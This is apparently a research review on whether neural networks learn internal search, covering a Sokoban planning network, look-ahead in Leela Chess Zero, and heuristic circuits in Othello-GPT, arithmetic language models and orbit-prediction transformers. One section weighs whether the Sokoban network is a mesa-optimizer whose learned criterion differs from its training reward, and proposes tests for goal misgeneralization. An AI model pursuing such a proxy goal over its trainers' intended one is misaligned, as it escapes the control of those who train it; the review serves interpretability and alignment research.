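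There is no sign that the network first memorized solutions, as networks trained on modular addition did, and it had little opportunity to. It trained on 900,000 levels, and the median level takes 30 moves to solve. After 19 million moves, it had averaged 21 moves per level, so it could not have solved every level even once, let alone learned the solutions by repetition.

Memorizing the levels later would also have been difficult. A 30-move solution takes 60 bits at 2 bits per move, so 900,000 solutions take 54 million bits. The network has 1.29 million parameters, or about 41 million bits at 32 bits each, and it needs many of those parameters for other things. Comparing success on training levels and new levels at each stage would test for a memorization phase more directly, but neither team reports this comparison.

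Before the network had usable plans, it must have reacted to the board in some simpler way, so it may have shifted from heuristics to planning. Nobody has analyzed the early copies of the network closely enough to say which heuristics they used.

Neither team reports how simple the network was as planning emerged, whether measured by norm, compressed size or local learning coefficient. Neither applied weight decay to the recurrent layers, where the planning happens. Both teams penalized only the network's outputs and the weights of its last layers, and Taufeeque and colleagues believe their own penalty had "essentially no effect".

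The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a preference for simple solutions produced the search. The method does look compact. An extension kernel has nine weights for each pair of channels it connects, and the network uses the same nine at every square on every run. But much of that compactness comes from the designers, who built the network so that it has to share weights this way. The need to handle new levels may also have been enough to favour a general method. Separating these explanations would require comparing the planning network with one that plays equally well by reacting, and no such network is known.

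### Networks that cannot repeat their layers

If search depends on repeating steps, a network without recurrence should plan worse or not at all. Both teams tested this with a ResNet, a standard image network that passes the board through a fixed stack of layers and starts afresh at every move.

Bush and colleagues' probes could also read plans in the ResNet they trained, which had 24 blocks of layers. Readings of box pushes improved up to about the tenth block, and readings of the player's moves up to about the sixteenth, which suggests that the ResNet plans the box pushes first. In the four levels they illustrate, routes grow and change from one block to the next much as they do in the recurrent network, although only two of the levels have a workable plan by the tenth block. Edits made with the probes also changed the ResNet's behaviour, most reliably when they were made in the first block.

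A probe that read all nine blocks of Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The plan didn't improve over the course of a level, which is what one would expect if the network has to rebuild it at every move. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, while the recurrent network solved 76.6% with less than half the parameters.

A network can therefore form long plans without recurrence, though recurrence seems to make the plans better. The evidence that a ResNet compares routes is preliminary, because it consists of a few illustrated levels and nobody has traced the mechanism in the network's weights.

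Reusing layers doesn't always improve play. Bush and colleagues also trained two recurrent networks that performed nine steps per move and kept their memory between moves. One ran a single layer nine times, which made it the shorter program, and the other ran nine different layers once each. After 100 million moves of training, the single-layer network solved 84.9% of new levels and the nine-layer network solved 94.2%.

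### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The Sokoban network's plans determine its actions, whereas the regression networks that von Oswald and colleagues put forward as examples of mesa-optimizers only made predictions.

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network has a learned value that differs from the reward used in training. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, so a longer route is worth less, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually picks the shorter route only because routes grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one is complete first.

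To show this, the researchers set up a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route, and started the network with most of both routes already drawn. When each route had two squares left to draw, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. As Taufeeque and colleagues say, this difference from the training reward is harmless, but it is an example of a network choosing by a criterion that only approximates the one it was trained on.

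It is more doubtful whether that criterion is an objective represented inside the network, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The network has an output that estimates future reward, probably by counting the squares on its planned routes, but there is no evidence that it uses the estimate to choose between routes. Its goal consists of weights that start routes at boxes and targets and weights that stop routes at walls. Researchers have not found a separate goal that they could replace to make the same planning mechanism plan for something else, whereas general-purpose search in johnswentworth's sense would need to accept many different goals.

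The planning rules are also closely fitted to Sokoban on one board size. The network's last layers accept only a 10×10 grid (the playing area and its outer walls), so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a simple probe to test larger levels. The modified network solved some levels three to four times as large as any in training. But it failed on zigzag corridors from 16×16 upward, however long it ran, because activations faded as routes grew. Looped transformers failed similarly when each repetition erased a little of the graph.

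On a 40×40 board, the network's routes died out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 allowed it to solve such a level. With larger factors, it could get stuck on a wrong route while the rest of its activations changed chaotically. A search program written by hand would need no such adjustment. When Bush and colleagues trained the same type of network on a small version of Pac-Man, they found only weak signs of planning, limited to about the next 16 moves.

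The network could be a mesa-optimizer despite being narrow, because the 2019 definition doesn't require one to work on other tasks or at other sizes. Whether it is one depends on whether a preference spread over many weights counts as an objective, or whether the objective has to be a distinct part that the search uses. The claim that the network settles the question is therefore too strong, although the network comes closer to settling it than any of the earlier cases.

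The experiments so far have changed the Sokoban network's route to a target, but they have not tested what it treats as a target. To test whether it could pursue the wrong goal, as the maze agent did with red objects, researchers would need levels that separate the targets from some feature that always accompanied them in training.

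## Chess: look-ahead that learned preferences can override

Researchers have found look-ahead in a chess network, meaning that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. This would be unexpected if search needed repeated steps and a lack of shortcuts. The Sokoban network could run its layers repeatedly, and its puzzles offered few shortcuts, but a typical chess network passes each position through its layers once, and familiar patterns often suggest a good move without any calculation. Researchers have also found positions where the look-ahead works but the network plays a different move.

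### A network trained on the results of a search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with a separate tree search program that explores possible continuations. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The most studied version of the network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Without the search program, it chooses a move in a single forward pass. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the activations for the squares involved.

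Networks of this kind play well without external search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on 10 million games annotated by Stockfish 16, then the leading chess engine. The transformer reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that a newer Leela network is rated 75 points higher than that transformer and uses less than 2% as much computation per move.

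Both networks learned from the results of a search, though. Leela's search program repeatedly follows moves from the current position. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of

$$q + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n},$$

where $n$ counts the visits to that move so far, $T$ counts the visits to all moves from the position, $q$ is the average value of the positions reached through the move, $p$ is its probability from the policy network and $c$ sets how much the search explores.

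Suppose the program has made 100 visits and $c$ is 2. A move with a policy probability of 60%, an average value of 0.1 and 80 visits scores 0.25. A move with a probability of 5%, an average value of 0.5 and 4 visits scores 0.70, so it gets the next visit. The search can therefore correct the network's initial ranking of the moves.

Each move's share of the visits then becomes the policy's training target. If the program gives 600 of 800 visits to a knight move, training pushes the network to give that move a probability of 75%. Monroe and colleagues write that the play of the search is "distilled back into that model". The network in most of the studies learned from searches run with an earlier Leela model.

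The network's look-ahead may therefore be a compressed copy of search results, and simplicity bias alone may not have produced it. Training rewards the network for matching answers that depend on what happens several moves later. But the target contains only the share of visits each move received, not the lines the program examined, so the network has to learn its own way of predicting those shares and could have relied entirely on pattern recognition.

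### Future moves inside the network

The first evidence that it does more came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They did not expect look-ahead in every position, so they selected difficult ones. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those the main network got wrong, since it might not represent the winning line at all, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

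In one of them, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should depend on its activations at h4 when choosing the knight move, although the rook is not there yet.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They altered each position slightly, in a way that strongly affected the main network's answer but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then patched the main network's activations from the altered position into its run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

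They compared this with the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which obviously matter. The most influential remaining square in each puzzle produced an average reduction of only 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

An attention head in layer 12 carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

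Other heads, which attend along the moves of a particular piece such as a knight or a rook, help with the consequences of future moves. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked the information they carry out of its landing square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move.

A probe given the first move's landing square identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random parameters.

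These results apply to a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. This was true of only 47% of the puzzles before selection, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also studied only the best line and did not test whether the network compares it with others, so their evidence supports look-ahead but not search.

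### One line or several

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines in the same network. Activations at the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes identified its landing square only poorly, though better than in a random network.

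The head in layer 12 also carries information back from these later moves. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just landed and the player then moves somewhere else. This pattern can occur at moves one to three or three to five, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths. But this head matters more when checkmate is near, while another head in the same layer is more active when it is not. Cruz's findings partly match the prediction, based on the view that heuristics dominate, that the network would use different circuits for different positions.

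Cruz then tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about a 50% probability each. Disturbing the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. The future moves of both lines therefore affect the choice.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probabilities must add up to one. Anything that lowers one move's score automatically raises the other's probability. The experiment shows that each first move's score depends on its own continuation, but the two lines may not affect each other until the network turns the scores into probabilities.

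In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found much the same separation in a newer Leela network. They broke its activations down into features, each of which responds to something specific, such as squares that an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two preferred moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, only about 7% of the features on the two lists combined appeared on both. When the network was confident, the overlap was below 2%. Features for one move also affected later features for that move much more than later features for the other.

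So the network evaluates several candidates in parallel and favours the one with the highest score, which is a limited form of search. A chess search also has to check whether the opponent has a better reply, and there is little sign that the network does this. Cruz found no significant direct role for the opponent's moves when they landed on squares that the other moves did not use, although probes could read some information about them. No one has shown the network following a bad line and dropping it after finding that it fails, as the Sokoban network does with routes. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

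The playing results also suggest that the network's internal comparison of moves is incomplete. Monroe and colleagues tested their newer network on 10,000 puzzles. It solved 93.5% when it played the move with the highest policy probability, and 97.2% when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best. The second method is a one-move search outside the network and uses about 20 times as much computation. It would add little if a single forward pass already compared the moves well.

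### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues had studied only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined its failures using a version of the logit lens. This method feeds a network's intermediate activations directly into its output stage, which shows the move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

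They had the resulting policies play one another. The rating rose from 351 at the input to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the final output. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.)

Later layers play better overall, but they sometimes replace an earlier layer's correct move with a wrong one. In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen on f1. The table gives the probabilities of the sacrifice and of two quiet queen retreats.

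| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 59.3% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They applied Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, but kept puzzles that an intermediate layer solved and the final output did not. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they tested, but studied the causes in only one network.

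An intermediate layer could have found the right move by luck or with a simple rule such as preferring checks. The researchers therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the same attention head carried information back from it. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the example above, setting the one attention weight to zero reduced the sacrifice's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

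Look-ahead was therefore still working, but this doesn't show that it had found every lost solution. A stricter test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the first choice at layer 13. Setting the single weight to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing all the head's other weights did so in 9.8%. Setting the single weight to zero and also cutting the matching connection in a second head removed it in 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other paths. In the remaining puzzles, heuristics may have been enough to find the move.

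### A preference for safe play

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To measure this, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older engine whose human-written rules score features of a position such as king safety. If $c(s)$ is the score of position $s$ and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, the preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change in the score:

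$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives the move. For example, a layer that gives 70% to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 30% to one that loses 20 has a preference of +1. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Their preference for making threats declined.

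The researchers then steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations. The most effective direction reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The researchers had chosen the direction's strength using that set. At the same strength, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set. Random directions helped far less.

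This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are usually aggressive moves, so making the network play more aggressively should improve its results whatever caused its mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues found that the directions worked partly by encouraging captures, checks and sacrifices, but the direction for the opponent's threats helped more than this effect would predict. They have not identified how the parameters produce the preference. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so most of the loss occurs in the feed-forward step that follows.

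The training target does not seem to cause the forgetting. On the forgotten puzzles, the self-play search gave the winning move 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. More likely, the network learned to prefer cautious moves from ordinary games and applied that preference too widely. The preference is often useful, since without the last layer the network would choose the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it now solves.

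Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network, which preferred a pawn capture to an immediate checkmate. The network gave the checkmating move a probability of 28.8%. Switching off the feature that detected a White pawn that had no part in the checkmate raised this to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to the network overestimating the need to defend. This is only one position, but it shows how a consideration irrelevant to the winning line can decide the move.

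The network therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and either can determine the move. An algorithm inside a network can affect the output without deciding it, so predicting the move also requires knowing how the last layer weighs the look-ahead result against everything else. Someone who ran only the look-ahead tests on the queen sacrifice would find a working mechanism and could reasonably expect the network to play the sacrifice, even if the last layer favored another move.

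### What copying a search leaves open

The look-ahead could have arisen because it was a simple way to match the training target, but none of these studies tested that. They did not compare the network's parameter norm, compressed size or local learning coefficient with those of a network that plays equally well by pattern recognition. They also examined fully trained networks, so it is unknown whether look-ahead replaced earlier heuristics or developed alongside them. Memorized answers can't explain play at this level, because most games soon reach positions that never occurred in training.

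The reuse of one head at several depths looks like a sign of a simple, general procedure, but the separate heads for different kinds of position are some evidence against that. On balance, the findings fit the prediction of short look-ahead mixed with pattern recognition better than that of one procedure for all positions.

Imitation remains a serious alternative explanation for the chess network's look-ahead. The Sokoban network is better evidence here because it learned to plan without a planner to copy. For chess, a cleaner comparison would be a network of the same design trained only on the results of games played without search. Training on human moves would not rule out imitation, because people look ahead too.

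If the network's look-ahead copies the external search, it does so incompletely. Sandmann and colleagues restored that search and tested the full engine on the forgotten puzzles. The engine found the winning move in 53.7% of them when limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

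## Othello, arithmetic and orbits: networks that learned many partial rules

In the chess network, heuristics could override look-ahead. Some other networks seem to rely almost entirely on heuristics, even though a short exact rule for the task exists. The best-studied examples are networks that predict legal moves in Othello, do simple arithmetic or predict the orbits of planets. None of these tasks requires search, so they test only the part of the simplicity argument that says training favours short general methods. If networks learn many partial rules where a few lines of code would do, there is less reason to expect them to learn search because it is compact.

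### A board rebuilt from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if the new tile encloses a straight line of the opponent's tiles between itself and another of the player's own tiles. The enclosed tiles then change colour.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained to predict the next move in sequences of random legal Othello moves. Its training data contained only the names of squares, such as A4, and no board or rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) found that the model's top choice was illegal only 0.007% of the time in 1,024 test games.

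OthelloGPT first works out what is on the board, then uses that to find the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes can read whether a square is empty, "mine" or "yours" with over 99% accuracy from the middle layers onwards, and that editing this information changes the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they learned the board too.

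A program could reconstruct the board exactly by replaying the game and flipping the enclosed tiles after each move. But an accurate internal board doesn't show that the network does this, because many local rules could produce the same board.

### One rule and how it misfires

In 2024, a team in a training programme for alignment researchers looked for the method in the network's neurons. Their case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a second-layer neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the opponent has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank.

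The rule is a reasonable guess because the three squares lie in a line below A4, and a tile placed on A4 often encloses tiles in that line and flips them. But A4 may be legal only because of a line in another direction, and then the tiles below it keep their colours.

| B4, C4 and D4 before the move | What the move does to them | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|
| Mine, mine, theirs | B4 and C4 become theirs | Fires, correctly |
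| Mine, mine, blank | Nothing | Fires, wrongly |
| Blank, mine, theirs | Nothing | Stays silent |

In 13 of the 50 games the team checked, B4 and C4 did not both end up as "theirs". In six of these, one of the two squares was blank and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, it fired even though at least one square was still "mine". Later layers corrected the error every time, but the network took more layers to reach the right colour. In one game, it represented C4 as "theirs" after layer 1 (counting from 0), its representation was ambiguous after layer 2, and it was correct after layer 3.

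The neuron is also only part of the mechanism. It accounted for about 37% of the change in the network's reading of C4 in the position where the team discovered it. The team's best guess was that the network computes the whole board by adding up many such rules, whose errors mostly cancel. They could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

### Neurons for legal moves

The second stage is easier to check because it is possible to list every arrangement that makes a move legal. From a corner, for example, a line can run in three directions and enclose between one and six tiles, which gives 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036 patterns. The 2024 team looked in layers 4 to 6 for neurons that fire when one of these patterns is present. For 75.2% of the patterns, they found a single neuron that matched with an F1 score above 0.99, and for 90.6% they found one with a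 score above 0.9. One neuron often covers several patterns that all make the same move legal.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted each neuron with a small decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, but much less accurately when they removed those neurons.

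A more targeted test found a smaller effect. For each square, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern was present, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The effect is specific, so the neurons do what their trees describe. The researchers take its small size as a sign that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves.

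The evidence is weaker for the first stage. Maar identified neurons that appeared to flip particular tiles under particular conditions. For each move, Maar then disabled every neuron except those whose conditions the move met. If the rules were enough, the network should still have flipped the right tiles. It did no better than with every neuron disabled, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but tested only one family of rules and warns that the code may contain a bug.

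Maar also found a more uniform pattern in the attention layers, which seem to copy each tile's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the tile. This simple description matched the attention layers' output for 82% of occupied squares. Othello-GPT may therefore combine one rough procedure for the whole board with many local corrections.

### 226 − 68 in a language model

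In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a bag of heuristics in four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position of the input, where neurons in the second half of the network raise the logits of possible answers. To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers replaced all activations outside it with averages. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance (its "faithfulness"). They could then keep only 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, and the model still answered correctly.

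That leaves 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues sorted them by what makes them fire and matched 91% to types of heuristic they had defined, such as a range of values, a remainder or a pattern of digits. Here is how some of the rules they describe apply to 226 − 68 = 158.

| The rule applies to | Does 226 − 68 fit? |
|---|---|
| Problems whose first number is even | Yes |
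| Results between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| Results divisible by 8 | No |
| Problems with two equal numbers | No |

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it can't pick out 158 by itself. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of results with 5 as the tens digit, a third does the same for results ending in 8, and each of the three adds one point. Then 158 gets three points while 155, 168 and 258 get two, so the right answer scores highest even though each neuron only narrows the possibilities.

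If the model works this way, removing a rule should mainly hurt the problems it covers. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on matching problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. Accuracy didn't collapse because other heuristics still supported the right answer. A shortage of rules doesn't explain the model's errors, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, though, these neurons together raised the right answer's logit by less.

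### No algorithm takes over

Small networks trained on modular addition first memorized the answers and later learned a trigonometric rule that replaced them. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a language model by examining saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually during training, and at each checkpoint those already present provided an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. When the researchers disabled 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem, accuracy fell close to zero at every checkpoint, so the model had no other working method to use instead. Heuristics were the main method from the first checkpoint tested to the last, and no general algorithm replaced them.

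This is the most direct evidence against a general method emerging late in training, but it comes from a model that never mastered the task. The finished Pythia-6.9B was right 43% of the time on problems with numbers up to 300, and only 4% of the time on subtraction. A model that eventually reaches near-perfect arithmetic might develop differently. Llama3-8B reached 95% and still relied on heuristics, but the researchers did not track it during training.

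### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and of Llama3.1-8B. They studied sums of two numbers below 100. In their account, the models represent a number $a$ by its size and by its position on circles that take $T$ steps to go round:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

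A line combined with a circle makes a helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix of the sum, much as the small networks added angles. For 26 + 32, the numbers are at 216° and 72° on the circle of 10, which add up to 288°, the position of 8. On the circle of 100, they are at 93.6° and 115.2°, which add up to 208.8°, the position of 58.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing GPT-J's activation for the first number in one sum with a helix fitted to the activation from a different sum. This raised the logit of the different sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. So the helix contains most of what the model uses for addition. They could not find the step that combines two helices into one, and they assume that it uses the trigonometric identities from modular addition. The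 helix of the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, and they say the helix method may be one of several working together.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 is responding to a position on the circle of 10, and one that responds to even numbers is responding to a position on the circle of 2, so some of the heuristics may be parts of the helix as they appear in individual neurons. But Nikankin and colleagues also tested for remainders after division by 7 or 11, which don't fit the four circles, and their account covers all four arithmetic operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix worked well for addition and subtraction, but for multiplication and integer division it described the activations less well than a standard statistical summary. These models plausibly have something close to a general formula for adding and a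 looser collection of rules for the other operations.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Newer models use heuristics too. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two quantities was larger. The exact rule is to convert both to the same unit, which in logarithms means adding the log of the unit's size to the log of the number. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 log of 110 is 1.96 higher than that of 1.2, but metres add 2 more than centimetres, so the total for 1.2 m is higher by 0.04.

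The models did well when the margin was wide and badly when it was narrow. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that were close, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly it preferred one answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, these cues point to different answers.

Sasaki and colleagues also edited the activations that represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. These edits steered the answer better than edits to the two converted lengths did, which is good evidence that the model handles numbers and units separately. This result doesn't show that the cues are crude, because a model that added the two differences exactly should respond to the same edits. The case for heuristics therefore depends mostly on the pattern of errors.

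### Orbits without gravity

Newton's law of gravitation is perhaps the best-known example of a short rule behind varied data. The force between a planet and its sun, with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a distance $r$ between them, is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (where 1 is perfect).

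They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity by training it a little further, to output the force on a planet. A network that already worked with forces should need few examples. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, this one predicted the rest poorly. The researchers next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and described its predictions using symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. The same test recovered Newton's formula from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

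Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate set of heuristics for each task, but they did not trace any of those heuristics inside it. Symbolic regression will produce a formula for almost any set of numbers, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network's predictions are erratic than that it stores five laws.

In a related test on Othello, the researchers gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to games that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one with no earlier training scored 0.71. When they trained a network to output the board itself, it often got tiles wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Probes can recover the full board from Othello-GPT, but these results suggest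 that such networks don't readily use the board for anything except predicting legal moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit failure to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with an unrelated random representation for each. It had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, which it did only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute accurate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers plain coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors.

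What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force came out at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions are enough for Newton's approach, because over a short time step $\Delta t$

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

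where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the position and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the acceleration due to gravity. The equation also makes the probe result less impressive. A network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two has more or less computed the acceleration already.

The networks with 100 positions made better predictions. Fitting an ellipse is a general method for these orbits, and it is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces. So a network can miss the law that physicists consider simplest and still learn a method more general than a bag of heuristics. The evidence is limited to simplified orbits and to probes, which can't show that the networks use the quantities they encode.

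### When a pile of rules is an algorithm

A reader of the 2024 Othello findings objected more generally that a short algorithm can look like many unrelated checks when it runs in parallel. A program can find legal moves with a few nested loops that start at each square, step in each direction along the opponent's tiles, and check whether one of your own comes next. A transformer has too few layers to make these checks one after another, so it has to make many of them at once, with different neurons for different squares. Someone examining those neurons would therefore find a long list of patterns instead of a loop.

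This reply is strong for the legal-move stage, since the neurons match the same patterns that the loops would check. It is less convincing for reconstructing the board. An exact algorithm run in parallel would contain no check that marks B4 as the opponent's when it isn't, but the A4 rule made that kind of mistake in seven of 50 games.

The reply also affects how we should count bits. Each of the 1,036 patterns takes 12 bits (6 for the square, 3 for the direction and 3 for the number of enclosed tiles), so listing them all takes about 12,400. The loops might take 2,000. But an ordinary transformer needs separate weights for each check, so it can't benefit from the shorter description. The same was true of the search step in the puzzle game. Both figures are also tiny for a network with 25 million parameters. None of these studies measured the norm, compressed size or local learning coefficient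 of a network that uses heuristics, so we don't know whether a simpler solution was available to any of these networks.

The objection remains largely untested. In Othello, one could test it by checking whether the rules for different squares are copies of a single rule, shifted across the board. Singh and colleagues' decision trees could supply the rules, but the researchers did not make this comparison. For addition, the work on the helix comes closest to a test, because it fits one formula to many neurons whose patterns seem separate.

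### Too few layers, or too little training

Another commenter doubted that an exact method for tracking the board would fit in Othello-GPT. Whether a move flips a tile depends on the colours left by earlier flips, so the obvious program needs up to 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. The network also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move and update it, because that board exists only in the later layers, and the early layers can't read from those.

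This explanation fits Maar's observation that probes in each layer read the board accurately up to some point in the game and less accurately after it, as one would expect if a layer can update the board by only a limited number of moves. The explanation is still untested, because none of these studies trained a looped or much deeper network on the same games. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic, because subtracting one three-digit number from another by the school method takes only three steps and Llama3-8B has 32 layers.

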